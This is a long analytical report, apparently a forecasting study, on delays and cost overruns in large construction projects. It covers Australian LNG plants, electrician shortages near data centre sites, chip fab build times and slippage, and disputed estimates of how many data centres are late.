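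Ellis and colleagues tried to separate the causes of high costs more systematically by comparing a planned Australian plant with a Canadian one. They found that delivering gas to Japan would cost 20 to 30 percent more from Australia. Lower labour productivity accounted for only 7 to 8 percent of that gap. Tax and less productive gas reservoirs each accounted for several times as much, and design, freight and inflation also contributed. However, they studied why Australian plants were expensive, not why they overran. Australian labour productivity also looks better against Canada than it would against the United States, because Australian crews took 8 percent longer than Canadian crews to do the same work but 30 percent longer than American crews.

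Gas plants also overran in countries without Australia's boom. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie, cited in Mining Weekly's *Australia's next wave of LNG projects need to be better executed*, put the average overrun at 40 percent for Australian plants and 33 percent worldwide. The worldwide average includes the Australian plants, so the gap between Australia and the rest of the world is wider than seven percentage points, but much of the overrun was not specific to Australia.

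Consultants at RISC, an Australian advisory firm, blamed owners' early decisions. Its chief executive told Energy News Bulletin that choices about location and duplicated infrastructure had often cost far more than the pay of an electrician or welder. His colleague Wilkes (2016), in *Australian LNG*, also blamed owners for not working together. ACCR gives Wheatstone as an example. Chevron could have processed its gas at Woodside's neighbouring Pluto plant, where a trained workforce was about to finish construction. Instead it built a separate plant, with a pipeline that crosses Pluto's.

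### American construction in 2026

Building costs rose by more than 7 percent in a year in Pittsburgh, Baltimore and Dallas, compared with 3.9 percent across the United States, according to Oxford Economics' *Data Centre Boom Exacerbates Construction Labor Shortages in US* (2026). The consultancy links this to the concentration of data centres in places such as Virginia and Texas. It also reports that some specialised workers can double their pay by moving to a data centre project.

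The regional figures fit a labour shortage but do not prove one, because building costs also include materials and contractors' profits. Only Dallas is in one of the two states the consultancy names, although Baltimore is close enough to northern Virginia for workers to travel there. Data centres are also a small part of American construction, and Oxford Economics expects their share to be only 4.5 percent in 2030. They can still cause a severe shortage of electricians in one county while builders elsewhere have workers to spare.

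Contractors report a similar split. The Associated General Contractors of America (AGC), a trade association, surveys construction firms every year with NCCER. AGC's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026) included questions about data centres. About 58 percent of respondents said these projects had increased competition for labour, Hansen reported, and nearly half felt pressure to raise pay. The Daily Journal of Commerce's *Data center demands are adding pressure to a tight construction labor market* (2026) reported that 87 percent of firms had openings for hourly craft workers even though the rest of the market was cooling. Some state samples are very small. Georgia had more data centre capacity under construction at the end of June than any other state, but only about six firms there answered the survey.

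House builders in Abilene are losing workers to an enormous data centre that OpenAI, Oracle and the developer Crusoe are building nearby. Wristen, who owns a small electrical firm, lost five electricians to it, some of whom had worked for him for five or eight years. He pays $20 an hour, while the data centre offers $35, plus overtime and a daily allowance. Gene Lantrip, a local builder, told The Texas Tribune that his houses now take two months longer to build.

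The two businessmen's accounts show that when one employer can pay 75 percent more, it gets its electricians and other projects finish late, as in the worked example. Two accounts cannot establish how much of the delay comes from the data centre. Texas has about 71,000 electricians, so a site that employed 2,000 would need less than 3 percent of them. But few of them live near Abilene, and the small firms there feel most of the effect.

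Wealthy owners can therefore shift much of the delay onto houses, schools and offices, though less easily once they compete with one another. Electricity supply may also hold up a data centre before labour does. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck* treats power as the main constraint and skilled labour as a growing secondary one. Hiring more electricians won't open a site sooner if it has to wait another year for a grid connection.

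### How real the shortage is

Employers often say "shortage" when they mean that they can't hire enough people at the pay they would like to offer. To an economist, a shortage exists when employers want more workers at the going wage than are available, and higher pay should eventually end it. The difference matters for forecasts because paying more raises a project's cost, but a company that can't find workers at any realistic wage also faces delays.

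Most of the survey evidence comes from contractors, who benefit if the government pays for training or issues more visas. AGC, their trade association, asks for both. In its 2025 survey, worker shortages were the most common reason contractors gave for delays. Contractors with other problems also have a motive to give this reason, because clients can't blame them for a national shortage. At Gorgon, too, it was easier to blame labour than the poor supply of the island.

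Industry forecasts deserve similar caution. Fortune (2026) cited a model from another contractors' association in which each extra $1 billion of construction spending creates demand for 3,450 workers. But a 10 percent rise in construction prices would raise spending without raising the number of workers needed. And when technology companies announce $700 billion of spending in a year, much of it buys chips and other equipment that construction workers don't make.

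Contractors have complained of labour shortages since the 1980s, but long-run pay trends make those complaints look weaker. The Construction Industry Institute found that, after inflation, American construction workers earned $5.53 an hour less in 2014 than in 1974, while private-sector workers as a whole earned only $0.67 less. Construction's pay advantage shrank by almost half over that period. Changes in who does the work may explain part of the fall, but construction pay would probably have held up better if employers had been severely short of workers throughout those decades.

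The current evidence is stronger because it doesn't rest only on what contractors say. In December 2026, AGC reported that unemployment among construction workers had reached a record low. Employment grew by only 8,000 in November, which could mean that firms couldn't find workers or that demand was weak in parts of the market. Unemployment can also fall without a boom if the workforce shrinks, and immigration enforcement has reduced the supply of workers. But the pay gap in Abilene and the large cost increases in a few cities are hard to explain without competition for particular skills.

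Contractors' worries suggest that this competition is uneven. Associated Construction Publications reported that 82 percent of firms in a survey about the outlook for 2026 had trouble filling craft jobs, but the concern they mentioned most often was a slowdown or recession. Overall, the evidence supports a shortage of electricians and some other trades around the largest data centre sites, and a much milder shortage in construction as a whole.

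### Remedies, from weeks to years

A remedy that works in three months can save a project that one taking three years cannot. The worked example gives a sense of the difference. With equal sharing and no loss of productivity, the ten projects finish at month 15. Each row of this table makes one change:

| Change | All ten projects finish |
|---|---|
| None | Month 15.0 |
| Everyone works 55 hours a week instead of 40, with productivity 20% lower | Month 13.6 |
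| Factories do 10% of the work from the start | Month 13.5 |
| 1,000 electricians arrive from other regions at month 3 | Month 13.7 |
| 1,000 electricians arrive from abroad at month 12 | Month 14.7 |
| 1,000 apprentices start at month 0, each adding 30% of an electrician's output after supervision | Month 14.5 |

These are assumptions chosen to show the effect of timing, so the results do not rank the remedies in general.

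Longer hours help within days, but people tire, and many large sites already rely on overtime. Higher pay and allowances can attract travelling crews within weeks or months. Vattikuti and colleagues point out that this moves skilled workers without creating any, so it can cause shortages in the regions they leave. An analyst quoted by Hart Energy proposed longer rotations in Alberta, with crews flying in for an extended shift and then going home, because more people will take a remote job if they don't have to move there.

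Governments can make it easier for tradespeople to travel for work. Since November 2025, Texas has let electricians from Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas transfer their licences without starting again. This helps quickly, but how much depends on how many electricians are willing to leave those states.

Prefabrication takes longer to arrange but also reduces the work on site. A factory in a region with more workers can assemble and test pipes, cables and equipment, then deliver them as a module. The designer has to plan for this early, so it helps little once a project's foundations are in place. It makes the site depend on the factory's schedule. Wheatstone's modules arrived late, as did Ichthys's vessels from yards in South Korea.

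Contractors can also train workers to do tasks from more than one trade, so that fewer stand idle between jobs. Ogundare, Kassa and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of this approach and concluded that it can improve efficiency. But most of the studies relied on simulated data, and licensing rules limit who may do electrical work.

Immigration can help within months if the government allows it. Canada relaxed visa rules for 21 occupations during the oil sands boom, and contractors at Horizon brought in electricians and pipefitters from Portugal. Foster and Barnetson, in *Exporting Oil, Importing Labour, and Weakening Democracy*, attribute the rapid growth in temporary foreign workers mainly to such federal changes. The United States was instead restricting immigration in 2026, and Fortune reported that the crackdown had worsened the labour shortage and delayed projects. Visas were not filling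 the gap in 2025 either, when only 10 percent of firms in AGC's survey used temporary work visa programmes. The wider Alberta study that Marchand and Song contributed to warned that immigration alone could not solve a shortage, because so many countries want the same skilled people.

Owners of several projects can also build them one after another and keep the crews together. Companies racing to open first will seldom want to wait, but a second site that starts later with an experienced workforce may not finish much later than if it had started immediately with half the electricians it needed.

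Apprenticeships are the slowest of these remedies, but the only one that creates new licensed electricians instead of moving existing ones or saving their time. A boom can also undermine them. Completion rates among Alberta's apprentices fell over about 15 years while demand for the trades was high. If the rates had stayed at late-1990s levels, the province would have had about 38,000 more certified tradespeople by 2013. Small firms have less reason to train people if a data centre will then hire them away, as Wristen discovered. Meta has decided to fund training with CBRE, a property services company, which shifts some of the cost to a company that needs the workers.

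An apprentice electrician who starts in late 2026 will probably qualify too late to work on the data centres due to open in 2027, but the United States will still need more electricians. About 20,000 electricians leave the American workforce each year, and Deloitte reports that more than half of the 456,000 new construction workers needed in 2027 will replace people who retire.

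## Chip fabs

The 2026 Oxford dataset has no category for chip fabs, so a forecaster has to rely on the histories of a few recent fabs and on statistics about how long past fabs took to build, which leave out their planned dates. Some of the recent fabs are late because their owners chose to wait for customers. These delays are poor evidence of how long a fab takes when its owner is in a hurry.

### From permits to full output

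A fab makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that pass through hundreds of machines, which the industry calls tools. Exyte, an engineering firm that has worked on nearly 300 fabs, puts the cost of a large one at more than $20 billion, including $4 billion to $6 billion for the building, Semiconductor Digest reported. An American fab goes through roughly these stages:

| Stage | Typical time | Main workers |
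|---|---|---|
| Permits and design | 8 to 18 months, or years with a full environmental review | Engineers and lawyers |
| Shell (foundations, frame and roof) | 12 to 18 months | Concrete workers, ironworkers, crane operators |
| Cleanroom, with its air, water, gas and power | About 12 months | Electricians, pipefitters, sheet-metal workers |
| Tool installation and qualification | 7 to 24 months | Pipefitters, welders, electricians, toolmakers' technicians |
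| Rise to full output | Often a year or more | Process engineers and operators |

These times are rough estimates, based largely on companies' current plans, and the stages overlap.

Permits can take longer than the building work. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) cites a White House report that clean-air permits take 12 to 18 months for some large projects. Before Congress agreed to subsidise fabs in 2022, CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* warned that federal money could also trigger a review under the National Environmental Policy Act. The 1,276 such reviews in a government count from the 2010s took 4.5 years on average. Congress exempted many subsidised fabs from these reviews in 2024.

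Building a fab's shell and cleanroom together takes two years or more. A cleanroom filters its air because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. The American memory-chip maker Micron had broken ground on a cleanroom in Hiroshima by July 2026 and plans to move tools in during the second half of 2028, according to Evertiq's *Micron breaks ground on new cleanroom at Hiroshima facility* (2026).

Tool installation needs some of the scarcest trades. In Exyte's example, a fab has 2,000 tools with an average of 50 connections each, or 100,000 pipes, ducts and cables in total. Many of the pipes carry very pure gases or water, so a careless weld can contaminate the product. Exyte estimates that building such a fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. If each person works 2,000 hours a year and the job lasts two years, that requires an average of 7,500 to 10,000 people.

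During qualification, engineers run test wafers and adjust the tools until enough of the chips work. An advanced chip takes around three months to pass through a fab, so engineers who need to see finished chips can make only about four rounds of changes a year. Hiring more people does little to shorten those three months. Customers must also check that their designs work on the new production line. A fab can therefore look complete for a year or more before it ships many chips.

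### Build times by country

The best statistics on build times are in VerWey's study, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It uses an industry database, World Fab Forecast, and covers about 635 new fabs that began construction in 1990 or later and were in production by the end of 2020, excluding expansions of existing fabs. They took an average of 682 days, a little under two years, to go from the start of construction to the start of production. Japan was fastest at 584 days, followed by South Korea at 620, and Southeast Asia was slowest at 781.

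| | Average days, 1990–2020 | Average days, 2010–2020 | New fabs, 2010–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 654 | 642 | 27 |
| China | 701 | 675 | 95 |
| United States | 736 (all the Americas) | 918 | 22 |

The average time to build a fab in the United States rose by 38 percent between the 1990s and the 2010s, from 665 days to 918. VerWey blames this partly on permits, but he counts from the start of construction, so his figures leave out the wait for permits needed before then. Permits could still explain part of the rise, though not all of it, if, for example, finished fabs had to wait for permission to operate.

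The American average for the last decade covers only 22 fabs, so a single fab can change it substantially. Intel began building Fab 42 in Arizona in 2011, left the finished shell empty in 2014 because it did not need the capacity, and opened the fab in 2020. If the database includes Fab 42, leaving it out would cut the average from 918 days to about 800 and remove nearly half of the apparent slowdown since the 1990s.

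The cut-off at the end of 2020 also makes recent fabs look faster than they were, because it leaves out slow ones that were still under construction. This probably understates China's construction times the most if it started many of its 95 fabs late in the decade.

Size alone does not seem to slow construction much. Fabs able to process at least 100,000 wafers a month took 655 to 731 days to build on average, depending on the region. The United States built none that large, so bigger fabs do not explain its longer construction times.

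### America and Taiwan

Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at Exyte, told an industry conference that a fab takes 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, from permits and design to the first wafers. He said a very large one in Taiwan had taken about 20. The American figure is about eight months longer than VerWey's average for the 2010s, which leaves out permits and design. The difference is a rough guide to the time those stages add.

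Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the higher cost to slow permits and to American builders not working around the clock. Blaschitz put more weight on experience. He said Taiwanese drawings leave out half the details that Western builders expect, because Taiwanese crews build fabs every day and already know them. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* reports that few American builders have the necessary experience, since the US had not built fabs on a large scale for more than 20 years.

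The claim that an American fab takes twice as long as a Taiwanese one probably exaggerates the gap. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* gives Taiwan's average as 19 months to handover, when the builders pass the fab to its owner. The American figure of 38 months runs until wafer production starts, which may be later. In VerWey's data for the 2010s, American fabs took 43 percent longer than Taiwanese ones. His Taiwanese average of 642 days, or about 21 months, is longer than Exyte's even though it excludes permits and design.

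Exyte has also given two different figures for construction costs. Blaschitz told the conference that construction costs about twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan, while the company says on its website that it costs at least 50 percent more in the West than in Asia. The company also says there that tools make up over 80 percent of a fab's cost and have similar prices everywhere, so a whole fab costs about 20 percent more in the West. That 20 percent estimate fits the higher construction figure. If the building accounts for $4 billion of a $20 billion fab in Taiwan, doubling its cost adds 20 percent to the total, but raising it by half adds only 10 percent.

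Higher costs and longer build times in America lead to overruns only if the owner has not planned for them. The risk is greatest for a foreign company that bases its estimate on its projects at home.

### Seven recent fabs

This table compares companies' first public target dates for seven fabs with the dates as of early December 2026. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced processors.

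| Fab | First target | Latest date or outcome | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | Production in 2024 | High volume in late 2024 | None |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | Production in 2026 | High volume in second half of 2027 | About 1 year |
| Intel Ohio, first fab | Production in 2025 | Operation in 2030 or 2031 | 5 to 6 years |
| Samsung Taylor, Texas | Operation in second half of 2024 | Full production in early 2027 | About 2.5 years |
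| Micron Idaho, first fab | First cleanroom space in 2025 | First wafer in mid-2027 | Up to 2 years |
| Micron New York, first fab | Construction from 2024, output in second half of decade | First concrete in July 2026, first output in 2029 or 2030 | About 2 years at the start |
| TSMC Kumamoto, Japan | Production by end of 2024 | High volume in December 2024 | None |

Some of the milestones do not match exactly. Micron's Idaho fab, for instance, could have opened its first cleanroom in 2025 as planned without producing a wafer until 2026.

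Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, is about two years behind its first target, according to either of two conflicting news reports. In September, *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026) reported that production had begun ahead of schedule. In November, *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that even trial operations were still a month away.

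*Micron pours first concrete at $100B New York chip fab* (Obando, 2026) describes the pour as more than a quarter ahead of the original schedule. But when Micron announced the site in 2022, it expected to start construction in 2024, so the "original" schedule must be a later one. Reports also disagree about when production will start. *4년 기다린 마이크론 뉴욕 메가팹…2029년부터 D램 생산* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, gives 2029 for the first memory chips, while *Albany just ran its first wafers on a new chipmaking tool* (2026) gives 2030 for the first wafers.

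### Trouble on site, waiting for governments, and weak demand

TSMC's first Arizona fab is the clearest case of construction trouble. In July 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, said the company had too few skilled workers to install the tools, and postponed the start of production from 2024 to 2025. TSMC sent experienced technicians from Taiwan, and according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), high-volume production began in late 2024. The fab met its original 2024 target even though it took about three and a half years from the start of construction, a year longer than the American average for the 2010s.

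The Kumamoto fab took about 32 months, with crews working around the clock. It makes older and simpler types of chip, so the comparison with Arizona is not entirely fair. Despite Kumamoto's reputation for speed, it took much longer than the Japanese average of 584 days, or 19 months. This may be because VerWey's production dates mark first output instead of high volume, or because the largest modern projects take longer than earlier fabs did.

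Governments delayed other projects. Micron could not start building in New York until it had completed an environmental review, which lasted into late 2025. Liu said in January 2024 that the timing and technology of TSMC's second Arizona fab would depend partly on how much the American government was willing to pay. A company negotiating a subsidy has a reason to say this, so the subsidy may not have been the real constraint.

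Intel's delay in Ohio was mostly deliberate. Slow progress on subsidies delayed the ground-breaking ceremony in 2022, but the company later slowed construction to match demand and protect its finances. It still adjusts the schedule to customer demand, according to Vugrincic's *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (2026). It now plans to finish building the first factory in 2030 and start operating it in 2030 or 2031 (EconoTimes, *Steelwork Advances at Intel’s Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31*).

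Samsung's fab in Taylor also lacked customers, according to press reports in 2025. The company then signed a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla. EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* puts full production in early 2027.

Micron's Idaho fab is harder to classify. The company had said it would open the cleanroom in line with demand, and soon after breaking ground in 2022 it cut investment because memory prices were collapsing. It may also have had ordinary construction problems. A Chinese financial news item, 东方财富网's *美光科技表示爱达荷州项目进展迅速* (2026), reports that by July 2026 Micron described progress as rapid, with a first wafer due in mid-2027.

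The average delay depends heavily on how a forecaster treats these postponements. Micron's New York fab has no precise first target for production, which leaves six fabs. Counting Ohio as 5.5 years late and Idaho as two gives these results:

| Fabs included | Number | Mean slippage | Median slippage | At least a year late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 6 | 1.8 years | 1.5 years | 4 |
| Without Ohio and Taylor | 4 | 9 months | 6 months | 2 |
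| Without Ohio, Taylor and Idaho | 3 | 4 months | None | 1 |

Leaving out the two clearest postponements cuts the mean delay by more than half. A sample this small can't establish much more. If the four remaining fabs were independent random draws, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of fabs that finish at least a year late would run from 7 to 93 percent. But TSMC owns three of the four, so they are not independent, and they are famous projects, not a random sample. Two have yet to reach production, so their delays could still grow.

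It is also uncertain which delays were caused by weak demand. An owner with a troubled site may prefer to say that it is waiting for demand, and a pause can hide problems that would have delayed the fab anyway. A company may also work less urgently on a fab whose chips nobody has ordered. Excluding these projects to remove the effect of weak demand therefore also removes some evidence about construction.

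Fabs are unusually easy to postpone because most of the money is spent on tools. VerWey puts the building shell at 20 to 40 percent of the investment, so an owner who has finished the shell may still have well over half the budget left. A dam stopped at the same point has used most of its budget and produces nothing. But postponing a fab can be a mistake. James (2026) reports in *Intel's fab roadmap examined* that Intel cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity.

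A customer who needs the chips has to allow for the owner postponing the fab as well as for construction delays. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of postponement, with an average delay of four years, as in Ohio and Taylor. If the average delay without postponement is nine months, the expected delay is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1.4 years. Demand for AI chips is strong in late 2026, which gives owners less reason to wait, so a forecaster could choose a lower probability of postponement. The probability should be higher for a fab that will need customers in 2030, because the chip industry has repeatedly gone from shortage to glut in less time than it takes to build a fab.

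### Overruns and enlarged plans

TSMC's planned spending in Arizona rose from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion by 2026. This increase of more than 2,100 percent should not be treated as a cost overrun, because the project also grew. The first plan was for one fab, while the latest increase alone, of $100 billion, is for at least four more fabs and for plants that package chips (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*). Micron also enlarged its plans when it raised its American investment to more than $250 billion, citing demand for memory (Chen, 2026, *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout*).

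Dividing by capacity gives a fairer comparison. In 2020 TSMC planned to spend $12 billion on a fab that could process 20,000 wafers a month, or $600,000 per wafer of monthly capacity. By December 2022 it planned to spend $40 billion on two fabs with a combined capacity of about 50,000 wafers a month, or $800,000 per wafer, an increase of 33 percent. Some of the increase paid for more advanced technology and some reflected inflation, so the true overrun was probably smaller.

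Intel's budget for its first two Ohio fabs rose 40 percent, from $20 billion to $28 billion. In March 2023, people familiar with Samsung's project told Reuters that the Taylor fab would cost more than $25 billion instead of $17 billion, an increase of at least 47 percent. One of them said construction accounted for about 80 percent of the rise. These look like genuine overruns, although the figures include inflation and neither project is finished. Samsung later announced a total of $37 billion for Taylor, but that included a second fab.

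### The closest recorded projects

A fab combines a complicated building with a large order for tools. Its cost overrun is a weighted average of the two:

fab overrun = b × building overrun + (1 − b) × tool overrun

Here b is the building's share of the budget. Exyte's figures suggest it is about a third in the United States, if a building that costs $4 billion in Taiwan costs $8 billion in the United States and the tools cost $16 billion in both. If the tools cost what the owner expected and the building overruns by 58 percent, the average for buildings in the Oxford dataset, the whole fab overruns by 19 percent. If the building instead overruns by 120 percent, the average for nuclear plants, the fab overruns by 40 percent.

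Oil and gas projects, with a mean overrun of 31 percent, fall between those results. They are probably the best single match for fabs, because they too have miles of pipe, specialised equipment and a difficult start-up. Solar farms resemble fabs only in using many repeated factory-made units. Connecting a solar panel is simple, while each tool in a fab needs its own gases, water, power and exhaust, and engineers have to get all the tools working together.

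Two thirds of a fab's budget goes to tools made in factories. This limits the cost overrun but not the delay, because the tools can't be installed until the cleanroom is ready. The four fabs without a clear postponement ran late by about 25 percent of the time planned from announcement to production. That is close to the averages of 28 percent for railways and 32 percent for buildings in the Oxford Global Projects data, but with only four fabs the match could easily be chance.

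Those classes are better guides to the average than to the worst cases. Six fabs are too few to estimate a P80 date, which a project has an 80 percent chance of meeting. A cautious planner could instead use the records for buildings, where one project in five slipped by more than 68 percent, and allow separately for postponement. On a four-year plan, a 68 percent slip adds about two years and nine months.

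### Building again at the same site

A second fab at the same site starts with much that the first one lacked, including roads, power lines, local suppliers and a trained workforce. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about two years to go from its first tools, in December 2022, to high-volume production. TSMC planned to start moving tools into its second fab in the last quarter of 2026, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. High-volume production there is due in the second half of 2027, so the same stage should take 7 to 14 months.

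The improvement is still only a plan, and Intel's experience is less encouraging. Intel has made chips in Arizona for decades, but it allows about two years for the same stage at Fab 62, its newest fab there. Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona* reports that Intel began installing tools in October 2026 and should begin mass production by late 2028. Intel originally expected the fab to operate in 2024. Building on a familiar site can be faster, but weak demand or a change of strategy can still delay a fab.

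TSMC's third Arizona fab is due to receive its first tools in September 2027. High-volume production would begin between April and November 2028 if the fab then takes as long as TSMC plans for its second, or around September 2029 if it takes as long as the first did. TSMC has promised production only by the end of the decade, so it could meet that target even if the third fab is no faster than the first.

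If the second fab reaches high-volume production on time in 2027, the forecast should move towards the earlier dates. A later delay would still be possible, because TSMC is expanding the site quickly. It broke ground on a fifth fab in December 2026, and if several fabs reach tool installation together, they will need the same pipefitters and technicians.

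## Data centres

A data centre is a building full of computer servers, with the electrical and cooling equipment to run them. The 2026 Oxford table of 23 project types has no row for data centres, so a forecaster has to borrow the record of some other type. Three candidates give very different answers:

| Project type | What it shares with a data centre | Mean cost overrun | Share with overrun above 50% |
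|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transmission | Transformers and substations | 8% | 4% |
| Buildings | Foundations, frame, roof and wiring | 58% | 28% |
| IT | Servers and networks | 73% | 18% |

### Which class fits

IT projects are probably the worst match for data centres. The IT records include software projects, whose cost depends on how long programmers take, while the owner of a data centre mostly buys finished servers from a manufacturer. Transmission and building projects each resemble part of the remaining work, so splitting the budget helps by allowing each part to be compared with the type of project it resembles.

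A typical large AI data centre costs about $44 billion per gigawatt (GW) of server power, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the largest American sites in a public database. Servers and other computing hardware account for $30 billion of that, and the building, electrical and cooling equipment, labour and land account for the other $14 billion. If the hardware costs what the owner expected and everything else overruns by 58 percent, the whole project overruns by 14 ÷ 44 × 58, or about 18 percent. If everything else overruns by only 8 percent, the figure for transmission, the whole project overruns by less than 3 percent. A 10 percent rise in hardware prices would add about 7 percentage points to either overrun.

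The case for the lower figure is that data centres are repetitive. A large campus consists of many similar halls with the same racks, chillers and switches, and the theory of modular natives predicts small overruns for projects made of repeated parts. There is some evidence that repetition speeds up construction. SynMax, which monitors construction by satellite, studied 138 American projects due in 2025. Its *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) reports that large projects went up as quickly as small ones, and that the median build took five months less than older data implied. The company credits closer control of suppliers and standard designs, which spare engineers from redesigning each site.

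This evidence is weaker than it looks. Large campuses made up 94 percent of the sample. If that is a share of projects, only about eight small ones were available for comparison. The 138 projects also averaged only 65 megawatts (MW), so most were probably single buildings or phases rather than whole campuses. Finally, a project can be built quickly and still miss its completion date if that date was too ambitious.

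The main argument against treating a data centre as modular is that every hall on a campus may depend on the same substation or gas pipeline. Those connections differ from site to site, and one late permit can delay all the halls at once. Until someone publishes results for data centres, the record for buildings is therefore the safer basis for estimating overruns on the part of the budget outside the computing hardware. An owner who already has a working grid connection and has built the same hall several times could reasonably assume a lower overrun.

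The Oxford Global Projects figures for buildings also offer a starting point for estimating data centre schedules. For a 15-month build, they imply a median delay of less than a month and a one-in-five chance of opening more than ten months late.

### From bare land to working servers

Construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, but the whole process can take much longer. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, write that more than four years can pass between buying the land and delivering the data centre. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data centre capacity. The usual steps are:

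1. The developer secures land, a supply of electricity and permits.
2. The developer orders transformers, chillers and switchgear (the switches and circuit breakers that control the power), ideally before building starts.
3. Crews clear the land, pour foundations and put up the shell.
4. Electricians and pipefitters install the power and cooling systems.
5. Engineers test these systems together, while technicians install the servers and connect them to the network.

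Many projects never get past the announcement. Developers often announce several sites at once to see which can get permits and power fastest (Latitude Media, 2026). Clearing the land is a much stronger sign of commitment. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) found only one cancellation, a solar farm, among energy projects and data centres with a combined 136 GW on cleared land. More could be cancelled, since many are still unfinished.

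Epoch AI also measures build times from the start of construction. For the large American sites it tracks, the time to reach 1 GW of total power ranges from 1 to 3.6 years. Total power includes cooling and other overheads, and is usually about 1.3 times the power of the servers alone.

To measure these times, Epoch AI combines satellite images, permits and company statements. It dates the start of construction from the first visible work or from permits. It assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is complete, to allow time for fitting out the interior and installing the servers. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch AI does not count the building as operating until there is evidence of that equipment. It estimates how much power a site can use by measuring the chillers and cooling towers in the images. This estimate can be wrong by a factor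 of two in either direction, although it was nearly exact in the two cases where Epoch AI knew the true figure.

The range of 1 to 3.6 years is partly a forecast. When Epoch AI published the range in November 2025, it expected five sites to pass 1 GW between January and July 2026, including Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle and OpenAI's at Abilene. The shortest time, 12 months, was xAI's own projection for its Colossus 2 site. The 150-day rule can also be wrong when problems arise late in a project, because a building with all its chillers in place looks finished from above even if engineers are still tracing faults inside.

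### How many are late

Estimates of how many data centres are running late vary widely. Sightline Climate (2026), which sells data on energy projects, predicted that 30 to 50 percent of the capacity due worldwide in 2026 would not be ready by the end of the year. In April, the Financial Times reported, using SynMax's data, that about 40 percent of American projects due in 2026 were likely to be more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026). In June, SemiAnalysis responded to the claim that half of American capacity was late or cancelled by saying that its own forecasts had hardly changed.

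| | Sightline Climate | SynMax | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects covered | About 140 worldwide, above 50 MW and announced since 2024 | American projects due in 2026 | North American projects that it considers likely |
| Measure | Opening after the end of 2026 | Opening more than three months after the owner's date | Change over six months in its own forecast for the end of 2026 |
| Result | 30–50% late | About 40% late | About 1% for large cloud companies' own sites, under 5% for leased ones |
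| Customers | Utilities, developers, investors, equipment makers | Investors, suppliers and energy companies | Technology and industrial companies, investors |

All three firms have something to sell. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* is an advertisement that uses the newspaper's story to promise clients earlier warning of future delays. SemiAnalysis gains if free estimates look worthless, because it charges for its own. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the underlying model is not public, so outsiders cannot check it. These interests are a reason to look closely at what each firm counted, though they don't make the figures wrong.

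Sightline counts a project as late only if it opens after the calendar year in which it was due. A project due in January 2026 could therefore open 11 months late and still count as on time, while one due in mid-December would count as late if it slipped by three weeks. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar 2026) reports the forecast as a share of projects, but Sightline's announcement gives it as a share of capacity. Sources differ in the same way on the result for 2025. Latitude Media reported that 26 percent of the 110 projects due that year were late, whereas Sightline's own summary, *Data center outlook* (Wang 2026), says that 26 percent of capacity slipped and that owners of another 10 percent of projects moved their dates without much notice.

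Sightline's figures for 2026 are also hard to reconcile. In February it counted 16 GW due that year, of which only 5 GW was under construction. If 30 to 50 percent of the 16 GW was going to be late, 8 to 11 GW would open on time. At least 3 GW of that would have to come from sites with no visible work in February, although Sightline says building usually takes 12 to 18 months. Either the forecast was too optimistic or Sightline had missed some of the construction.

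Sightline probably missed some capacity. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline counted nearly 6 GW coming online worldwide in 2025. SynMax estimates that about 11 GW was added in the United States alone. Sightline leaves out small projects and those announced before 2024, which may explain much of the gap. Knuhtsen and colleagues add that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction, though their figure may include buildings due after 2026.

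Their main objection is that counts like Sightline's include projects that were never likely to open on time. Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images show no work at the site. Cloudburst, a developer in San Marcos, Texas, promised 50 MW in 2026 as the first part of a 1.2 GW campus, but some public estimates listed all 1.2 GW for that year. An analyst who used those estimates would record 24 times as much late capacity as the developer had promised.

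This is a fair criticism, but SemiAnalysis's figures don't show that few projects are late. SemiAnalysis measures changes from its own forecast, which already assumes that many owners will miss their dates. It also adds up capacity across sites, so if one 300 MW project slips into 2027 and another opens early, the total stays the same. A forecast can also be wrong even if it barely changes. SemiAnalysis expected 21 GW in the United States in 2026, but SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* (2026) argued that the land for about 2 GW of that had not been cleared, and that several more GW would have to be built faster than is typical.

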